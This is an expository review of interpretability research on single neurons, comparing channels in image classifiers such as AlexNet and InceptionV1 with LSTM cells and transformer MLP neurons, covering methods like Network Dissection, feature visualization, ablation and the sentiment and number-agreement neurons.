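# Individual neurons in language models and how they compare with neurons in image models

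## What counts as a neuron in image and language networks

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and a neuron (many papers write "unit") is one position in such a list. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until its outputs improve. What a neuron computes is a by-product of training, not something engineers choose, so researchers need experiments to find out what it is. They have run these experiments on image networks since the early 2010s and on language networks since about 2015.

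Some neurons have an obvious function, such as detecting dog heads or tracking the sentiment of a product review. Others respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and in October and November 2026 researchers still disagreed about which kind is typical of large language models. A more basic difficulty in comparing image and language networks is that the word "neuron" refers to at least three different things.

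### Three definitions

Most of the classic work on images concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers in the filter's window by the filter's weights, adds the products and applies a nonlinearity, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 as linear combinations of the previous layer's neurons followed by ReLU.

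One filter therefore yields a whole map of numbers, one per image position, called a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "neuron" for a single position in the map, but most of its pictures are of channels. Treating the channel as the neuron is more convenient because the weights are the same everywhere, so a curve detector in the top left corner is the same detector as the one at the bottom right. But on a 14-by-14 grid a channel has 196 values for one image, and researchers who want a single score have to take the largest, the mean or some other summary. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) avoided this choice by pooling all positions in all images and marking the places where a unit's value was in its own top 0.5%.

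A recurrent network reads text one character or word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Here a neuron is one coordinate of that state. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied mostly the LSTM, a recurrent design with a memory cell for each coordinate, which it updates by the rule

new cell value = f × old cell value + i × g,

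where g is a candidate value between −1 and 1, and f and i are gates between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. With f = 1 and i = 0 a cell holding 0.5 goes on holding 0.5 for as long as the gates stay put. With f = 0.9, i = 0.2 and g = 1 it moves to 0.65. A cell can thus remember that a quotation is open, something no single channel in an image classifier has to do. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, worked with a network of 4,096 such units that updates after every byte of text.

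Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary to score the possible next tokens.

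The neurons are the hidden coordinates of the MLP. In the notation of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a neuron has an input vector w_in, a bias b and an output vector w_out. Given a normalized residual stream vector x, its activation is

a = σ(w_in · x + b),

where σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU or its smooth relative GELU. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream. At an activation of 3 it adds three copies of its output vector, and at 0 it adds nothing. The MLP's whole output is the sum of these contributions, plus a fixed bias in some models. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 neurons of this kind.

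An MLP neuron resembles a channel in that it applies the same weights at every position. But a channel takes input from a window of neighbouring positions, while an MLP neuron takes input from only one, after attention has already brought in material from earlier tokens. In a plain convolutional network, a channel's output goes to the next layer's filters. An MLP neuron instead adds its output, in the direction w_out, to a residual stream that all later layers share and that the model finally compares with its vocabulary. Researchers can therefore ask directly which tokens a language neuron promotes, a question with no equally direct equivalent for a channel in the middle of an image classifier.

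### Gated neurons

The formula above fits GPT-2 but not most recent models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that have adopted a different design, SwiGLU, in which the activation is a product of two terms. Google's Gemma models use a close variant. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set the design out neuron by neuron. There are now two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, and (leaving biases aside)

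activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x).

SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, a function that runs from 0 to 1. For a gate input of 2.0 the sigmoid is 0.88 and SiLU gives 1.76. If the second term is −1.5, the activation is 1.76 × −1.5 = −2.64, and the neuron subtracts 2.64 copies of its output vector from the residual stream. Changing the signs of the two inputs gives four cases:

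| Gate input | SiLU of gate | Second term | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2.0 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −1.0 | −0.27 | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| −1.0 | −0.27 | 1.5 | −0.40 |

A ReLU neuron's activation never goes below zero, and a GELU neuron's never goes below about −0.17, so the inputs with the highest activations show nearly all of either neuron's strong responses. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two poles may have unrelated roles. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore include the sign in the name, so L23/N8079− is the negative pole of neuron 8,079 in layer 23 of a Llama model. "Negative" does not imply suppression here. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which pole ends up positive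 after training is arbitrary.

Separating a neuron's positive and negative activations can still be too coarse. For *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded all four sign combinations of the gate and the second term separately. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector close to that of the token "again", while both of its reading vectors point roughly the opposite way. In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and its second term negative, which made the activation negative, although two such similar reading vectors should mostly give terms of the same sign. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The link to "again" appeared only when both terms were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time, for example on the word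 "once". The activation is then positive but small, because SiLU of a negative number is never below about −0.28, so a list of the neuron's highest activations would have missed the link.

### Why one axis might carry a meaning

A layer with 4,000 neurons produces a vector with 4,000 coordinates, one for each neuron, in a space that has infinitely many other directions. Studying neurons one at a time makes sense only if the coordinate axes differ from those other directions. When the architecture treats some set of axes specially, researchers say the space has a privileged basis.

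An example with two coordinates shows when this happens. Take the vector (0, 5) and a later component that reads it with weights (2, 1), getting 2 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5. Rotate the space by the rule (p, q) → (0.6p − 0.8q, 0.8p + 0.6q). The vector becomes (−4, 3), the weights become (0.4, 2.2), and the reading is still −1.6 + 6.6 = 5. The value that was on one axis is now spread over both, but later computations give the same results when their weights are rotated too. Now put a ReLU before the reading. In the original axes it leaves (0, 5) unchanged. In the rotated axes it changes (−4, 3) to (0, 3), which becomes (2.4, 1.8) when the rotation is undone, a different vector from the original. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same argument in matrix form: a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes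 the freedom to rotate, and so makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful by themselves. The elementwise gates of an LSTM single out its coordinates in a similar way.

The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, shows that applying the same rotation to all the matrices that read from or write to the stream leaves a transformer's function exactly unchanged, provided the normalization step treats all coordinates alike. Some models give each coordinate its own normalization gain, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts as an exception, though one can often fold these gains into the next matrix before rotating.

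In trained models, however, some axes of the residual stream do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model whose stream had 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. To test whether the model needed those particular axes, they trained a version with normalization that is unaffected by rotation, then rotated all its matrices at random. Its error on test text barely changed. They suspected that the extreme values came from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the computer stores the weights. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, as it found no privileged axes in the streams of small language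 models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. The extreme coordinates therefore seem to be a side effect of training that the model's computation does not need.

Bau and colleagues directly tested whether the axes matter to meaning in an image network. They counted the distinct visual concepts that matched at least one of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, then applied a random rotation to the layer. The count fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information. *Feature Visualization* reports a milder difference, based on inspecting pictures: random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues also scrambled the axes of GPT-2's MLP layers, but they measured how well neurons correlate with neurons in other models rather than how well they match labelled concepts, so their results can't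 be directly compared with the 80% drop. Arora and colleagues found that accounting for a behaviour in Llama takes far fewer MLP activations than coordinates of the MLP's output, which is what one would expect if only the activations have privileged axes.

A neuron does not necessarily have only one meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space.

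### The other use of the word in language research

Many studies of BERT, a widely used 2018 language model, and similar models use "neuron" differently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi's survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) applies the term to any single dimension of any component's output. By that definition, a layer of the base-sized BERT has 768 neurons and one attention head has 64. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that pass through a nonlinearity, such as the 3,072 in the hidden layer of the same block's MLP, and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension".

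The difference matters because a layer-output coordinate belongs to the residual stream, where the architecture gives little reason to expect single axes to be meaningful. If a BERT study finds that knowledge of grammar is spread over hundreds of these coordinates, that is not evidence that MLP neurons are hard to interpret, let alone that language neurons are more mixed than image channels.

### Five questions about a neuron

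Researchers ask several things about a neuron, and an answer to one seldom settles another.

- What does it respond to? The usual method is to run the network over a large dataset and collect the neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest.
- What does it add to the output? In a transformer one can read this partly from w_out, without running any text.
- What depends on it? This takes an intervention, such as setting the activation to zero or forcing it high and watching what changes.
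- Does it have one meaning, or several that look unrelated?
- Does the same neuron turn up in other models?

A neuron's activations can easily differ from what its weights suggest, as they did for the "again" neuron. A neuron's importance to the model's performance is a separate property, and Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods which match activations to concepts do not reveal it.

Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, including tests on real and artificial images and a hand-written set of weights that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour. They still could not fully rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus. Few studies of language neurons have been as thorough, partly because text is harder to work with.

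A person can look over a page of image patches and quickly see that all of them contain a curve. Researchers can also average the patches, or synthesize an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Synthesis helps to separate what drives the neuron from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Much less of this is possible with text. Sentences can't be averaged as image patches can, and there is no small step from "cat" towards "dog", so, as Sajjad and colleagues explain, the synthesis method does not carry over directly and researchers have had to devise workarounds.

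Context also makes neurons in language models harder to interpret. The word "once" activates the "again" neuron when "once again" would be a natural continuation, which depends on the preceding words. GLUScope shows 16 passages for each kind of activation, cut off two tokens after the one of interest, and the reader has to work out which preceding words affected the neuron. A pattern in a list of passages is therefore weaker evidence than a synthesized image, because the list doesn't separate what causes the activation from what usually appears alongside it.

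## What neurons in image networks respond to

Most methods for studying single neurons come from work on image classifiers, especially AlexNet and InceptionV1, two convolutional networks from the first half of the 2010s. The findings from that work are still the usual point of comparison for neurons in language models, though later research has qualified several of them. Nearly all of the image-classifier studies use "neuron" to mean a channel.

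### Patches from real photographs

Top-activating examples can mislead even when they are pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The nine patches that most strongly activated one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common because their foreground objects were all different, but the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

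*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) projects activations back to pixels to show what neurons respond to. To examine one activation, the method sets all the others in its layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer. Max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, has no exact inverse, so the method records where each maximum was and puts the values back there. The result looks like a small piece of the photograph in which the parts that contributed most stand out. Because it uses positions recorded for one photograph, it explains a single activation and not the channel in general. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method gave no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers of a different network.

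As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across some photographs. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. In one photograph, the strongest response was a poor guide to what mattered for the output, because that channel responded to the lettering on a car while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

### Synthetic images

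Feature visualization, which synthesizes an image to activate a neuron, avoids the problem of irrelevant background. The network's derivatives show which pixel changes will raise the activation, but following them without further constraints produces high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly and don't look like anything recognizable. *Feature Visualization* describes several remedies, such as penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, requiring the image to still activate the neuron when slightly shifted or rotated, or using a second model to keep the image close to natural pictures. Stronger constraints give more realistic images but make it hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the constraint.

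A single synthetic image may also show only one of the things that activate a neuron. For one InceptionV1 channel, simple optimization produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Optimizing several images together, with a reward for differing from one another, produced some without eyes and one with upward curves, but all had fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported fur as the common element, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

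Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much synthetic images and photographs help people predict what activates a channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Experts did no better than lay people. To make the task as easy as possible, the experimenters picked the new photographs from the extremes of each channel's activation range, so the scores don't show how well people would predict moderate activations.

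A more serious doubt is whether networks process synthetic images in the same way as photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first built a network that processes them differently. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and used it to make a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. Scrambling the visualizations of the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way reduced its accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

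Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so they also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualization for each output class and compared its activations in every layer with those from real photographs of that class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activations from a cat visualization were about as different from those of cat photographs as activations from photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They also proved that knowing where a function's maximum and minimum lie is not enough to predict its other values, unless one already knows a good deal about the function. They recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, but not for confirming claims about it. The layer-by-layer test used visualizations of output units, so it does not directly undermine visualizations of neurons in early layers, but the mathematical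 argument applies to those too.

### Object detectors in networks that never saw an object label

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One learned to classify ImageNet photographs by object. The other learned to classify 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, with no labels for the objects in them.

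"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" describes two experiments on networks trained to classify scenes. In the first, the researchers took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed objects one at a time, starting with the least important, and stopped just before the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms. To find out what each unit responded to, they then showed online workers the 60 image segments that activated it most strongly. The workers named a common theme in their own words, marked the segments that didn't fit and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three-quarters of the segments fitted the theme.

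The last pooling layer of the scene network had 256 units. According to the workers' labels, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp. But 115 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may reflect incomplete learning, or may describe the scene by its textures and parts.

Across object classes, the number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for identifying a type of scene (0.84) than with how often it appears in photographs (0.54). This is good evidence that the task shapes what neurons detect. The evidence about individual units is weaker, because the workers who identified each unit's theme saw only its strongest activations, and a theme that fits those may not fit the rest.

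### Network Dissection

Labels in workers' own words are slow to collect and hard to compare between networks. Network Dissection replaces them with photographs in which people have already labelled the pixels. Bau and colleagues combined several datasets to cover 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and scored each channel in five steps:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and find the value that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
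2. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above that value.
3. Compare the marked pixels with the mask for a concept, meaning the pixels that carry its label.
4. Divide the number of pixels in both sets (the intersection) by the number in at least one (the union), adding up the counts over all relevant photographs. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
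5. Repeat for every concept and keep the one with the highest IoU. If it is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector of that concept.

Suppose a channel is active on 400 pixels, lamps cover 500 pixels, and the two areas overlap on 200. The union is 400 + 500 − 200 = 700 pixels, so the IoU is 200/700 = 0.29, far above the cut-off of 0.04. With the same two areas, an overlap of 35 pixels would also pass, since 35/865 is just over 0.04, so a channel could count as a "lamp detector" with less than a tenth of its active area on lamps.

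A low IoU can also understate how well a channel detects a concept. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the channel is active on 0.5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when every active pixel lies on the concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found an airplane unit with an IoU of only 0.09 in VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network that they trained on scenes. Yet a threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where chance would be 50%.

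Bau and colleagues had people check the method on AlexNet trained on scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the work, break down the results by type of concept:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units people could interpret | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
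| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units whose automatic label people accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

People could interpret 59% of the units in the first layer, 49% in the second and 76% in the last. These counts are based on human judgement, not on the IoU cut-off. The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, because the dataset had too few colour and texture concepts to describe what those units responded to. Any unit that detects something outside the list of concepts will score poorly, however consistently it responds.

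In VGG-16, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts by IoU: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. These figures can't be compared directly with those for AlexNet, because Bau, Zhu and colleagues had by then changed the method, marking the top 1% of positions and using a segmentation model instead of human labels. The figures are also counts of concepts, and several units may match the same one.

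The rotation test, in which AlexNet's last convolutional layer lost 80% of its matched concepts, also used this measure. The result was surprising because Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found random directions just as meaningful as single neurons. In the extended account, partial rotations caused smaller losses, and the drop also occurred in networks trained on ImageNet and on a second set of scenes. To test whether a rotated layer is harder to use, the researchers froze the lower part of a network and retrained the upper part on its output. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Because a network can perform about equally well with axes that match few concepts, good performance alone does not explain why the trained axes match so many.

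How a network is trained affects what its neurons respond to. Batch normalization, which rescales activations to speed up training, considerably reduced the number of matched concepts. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is expected because its input had no colour.

The method's most obvious weakness is that it gives each unit only one label. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced these labels with logical combinations of concepts, which describe a unit's behaviour more precisely. The combinations showed that many units had an abstract but coherent meaning that no single label had described.

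### Curves and changes of texture

Network Dissection examines thousands of units briefly, whereas Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months on ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 for *Curve Detectors*. They distinguished four claims: that curves themselves cause the neurons to fire, that colour and texture make little difference, that the neurons have no second function, and that together the neurons respond to curves in every orientation.

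Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 379 showed clocks, so the photographs alone could not rule out that it was a clock detector. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to neuron 379, which gives exactly how much each input contributed. They plotted the results as an image and found that the contributions came from the curved edges.

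To test for a second function, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images from across the neuron's activation range without seeing their activations. Strong activations nearly always occurred with curves, but they were rare. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weakly activating images had no curve that he could see. The researchers then weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, so that a hundred activations of 10 count as much as one of 1,000. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, since the pictures of contributions revealed faint curves in many images he had marked as unrelated. They may be right, but the 55% figure is weaker evidence that the neuron only detects curves than its strongest activations are.

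Simple line drawings of curves gave much clearer results, raising activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. As a curve rotated, one neuron's response faded while the next one's grew. Colour and filling had little effect. Angles activated the neurons less than curves did, and the response increased as the researchers rounded off the corner. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The hand-written version of these neurons, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021), responded similarly across a range of sizes and orientations.

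The claim that the ten neurons cover all orientations has needed the most revision. They leave gaps, which Cammarata and colleagues attributed partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reexamined the same early layers with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It found curve detectors missing from the family of single neurons and split some neurons with mixed responses into simpler features. The original ten still detect curves, but studying only individual neurons had missed part of what the layer represents.

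*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less expected family of neurons than curve detectors. These 15 neurons, in the layer before the curve detectors, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. A typical example is a hummingbird's head in focus against a blurred background. Synthetic images, photographs, artificial patterns and the network's weights all supported this description. Each detector draws on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones. On one side, its weights are positive for the first group and negative for the second, and on the other side the signs are reversed. In the next layer, eight of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to these detectors help to find boundaries, such as the edge of an object.

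These descriptions are among the best supported for any neurons, because the methods behind them have different weaknesses. Photographs may contain misleading correlations, synthetic images may be unlike anything in normal use, and drawings cover only what someone thought to draw. But neurons in early layers that respond to simple geometric stimuli are the easiest cases, and researchers didn't choose them at random, so they show how well a neuron can be understood but not how well researchers understand most neurons.

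### From edges to objects

Later layers of an image classifier generally respond to more complex features. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. *Feature Visualization* describes a similar sequence in InceptionV1, from edges to textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

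Human ratings of AlexNet show that the proportions of different unit types change gradually across layers. Colour units fall from 63% of the interpretable units in the first layer to 6% in the last, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. Raters already found 22 object units in the second layer, and 23 texture units remained in the fifth. The early object units were less clear-cut. A second group of raters accepted 68% of their descriptions, compared with 90% in the last layer.

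The order also depends on what the network does. Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied their method to a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers and found that the units matching the most objects and parts were in the middle layers rather than the last ones.

Even in a classifier, whether a neuron detects a shape or an object is partly a matter of judgement. One InceptionV1 neuron, just after the layer with the ten curve detectors, seemed to respond to upward curves and, for no clear reason, to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues decided it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

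## Cells that keep track of something in recurrent language networks

An image classifier processes each picture separately, so its neurons respond only to what is in the current picture. Neurons that respond to what is present are called detectors. A recurrent network carries its state from one step to the next, so it can also have tracking cells, which are neurons that hold a value across many steps. For example, a detector for quotation marks would fire on the marks themselves, while a tracking cell for quotations would switch on at the opening mark and stay on until the closing one, even though the letters in between could just as well appear outside a quotation.

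By this definition an image channel is a detector. For an LSTM cell, the forget gate f, which multiplies the old value at each step, is a rough guide to whether the cell is a detector or keeps track of something. When f is near 0, the cell keeps almost nothing. Unless new input keeps adding to the value, the cell can hold it for long only if f is very close to 1. After 230 characters, 10% of the original value remains at f = 0.99 and 79% at f = 0.999. Karpathy and colleagues recorded how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9 while their networks read test text. Several cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time. No cell had a forget gate consistently below 0.1, so by this measure no LSTM cell worked purely as a detector. The first layer of another recurrent design, the GRU, came closer because it made little use of its previous state.

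Some cells still behave much like detectors. Karpathy's (2015) blog post about the same kind of network, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes a neuron that did little except switch off sharply right after the first "w" of "www".

### Quotations, line lengths and brackets

Karpathy and colleagues trained their networks to predict the next character in either *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) or the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). To see what a cell did, they coloured each character of a passage according to the cell's value at that point. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly with each character until the line break. Another was on inside quotations. On source code, some cells came on inside comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger with deeper indentation, which marks how deeply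 a block of code is nested.

The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters in one passage. This is surprising because training passed error signals back through only 100 characters, to save computation, and so could never directly reward the network for remembering something over a longer span. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalize to long ones.

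They did not remove any of these cells to see whether predictions got worse. Their evidence that the network tracks such things comes from comparing its overall output with that of a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The LSTM was much better at predicting closing brackets and line breaks. It was only slightly better at predicting the closing brace of a block of code when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its lead grew until the braces were about 60 characters apart, then slowly shrank. So the network keeps track of open braces, but this comparison can't show which cells are responsible.

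*LSTMVis* (2016) presents a tool for inspecting recurrent networks and includes a test where the right answer is known. The network was trained on an artificial language of parentheses nested up to four deep, with digits that gave the current depth. Several hidden states seemed to follow the nesting level. A cell that clearly tracks something may therefore be one of several that track the same thing, even in a language with almost nothing else to learn.

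### The sentiment neuron

The unit that Radford and colleagues found tracks whether a review is favourable, a more abstract property than quotation marks or line breaks, which are visible in the text. They trained their network for about a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels and only to predict the next byte. They then ran it over labelled reviews and trained a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's state after the last byte. One unit had by far the most influence on the classifier.

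A simple threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy on film reviews from the site IMDB, while a classifier with all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded from this small gap that the network stores nearly all its information about sentiment in a single number. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the work, likewise attributes "almost all of the sentiment signal" to the neuron.

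The conclusion doesn't follow from those two figures. If many units carry the same information, one of them alone can do nearly as well as all of them together, and so could others. The missing experiment is to take the unit away. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the original network's weights on four sets of reviews, training a new classifier each time:

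| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews (products) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (film) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the first set accuracy rose slightly. The neuron alone did about three points worse than the full state on the three sets of short texts, so it came closest to the full state on IMDB, which has long reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units and trained a classifier on each group. Most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment neuron. A group of 100 units has an advantage over a single neuron, but a random 100 is only 2.4% of the network, so information about sentiment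 must be widely spread. A few other units also did about as well individually as the sentiment neuron.

However, they removed the neuron only from the classifier's input. The language model still ran with the neuron in place, and since every unit's value feeds into the others at the next step, the remaining units may have received some of their information from it. The experiment shows that sentiment can be read from other units, but not how much the model depends on this neuron when it predicts text.

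Radford and colleagues tested the unit's influence more directly by fixing it at 1 or −1 for every step while the model wrote reviews. The reviews were favourable at 1 and were complaints at −1, but some of the complaints contained a sentence of praise. Radford and colleagues think this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They printed random samples and did not report how often the method worked. The samples are still fair evidence that the unit influences what the model writes, even if much of the same information is also available elsewhere.

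Radford and colleagues describe the sentiment unit as an estimate of local sentiment rather than a summary of the review so far, and the network's state as a whole depends heavily on the latest words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford set, the accuracy of a classifier using the full final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, it took ten added words to cause a similar drop. Averaging the state over the whole text almost eliminated the effect but lowered accuracy on ordinary short reviews.

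### Carrying number from subject to verb

The most complete account of tracking cells comes from research on subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. To get this right, a network must store whether the subject is singular or plural while it reads another noun that may differ in number. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that do this in an existing network with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word.

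They built 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and counted a sentence as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Then they fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn and repeated the test. Only two units, 776 and 988, brought the network to around chance level on the hard sentences. These are the results for sentences with one noun between the subject and the verb:

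| Subject and intervening noun | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boy … car" | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| "boy … cars" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| "boys … car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| "boys … cars" | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. On sentences taken from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues could easily have missed unit 988 if they hadn't also used artificial sentences.

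Because an LSTM's gates are open to inspection, they could also follow how the units work:

1. At a singular subject, unit 988 opens its input gate and stores a negative value. Unit 776 does the same at a plural subject.
2. Over the following words, the input gate closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so the intervening noun hardly changes the stored value.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The weights from unit 988 to singular verb forms are negative, and a negative value times a negative weight raises their probability.

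These gates need a signal that marks the end of the subject's phrase. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict, from all the units, how deeply each word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure. Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights. Its activity rises from the subject to the main verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to both number units are extreme compared with those from other units, strongly positive to their forget gates and strongly negative to their input gates. So while unit 1150 is positive, the number units hold their values, and when it turns negative, they can take in new ones. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), builds on the same account.

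This is much stronger evidence than a coloured passage of text. The ablations, the gates and the weights all point to the same three units, and Lakretz and colleagues found the syntax unit with a test unrelated to grammatical number. They also replicated the key findings in networks trained from other random starting points.

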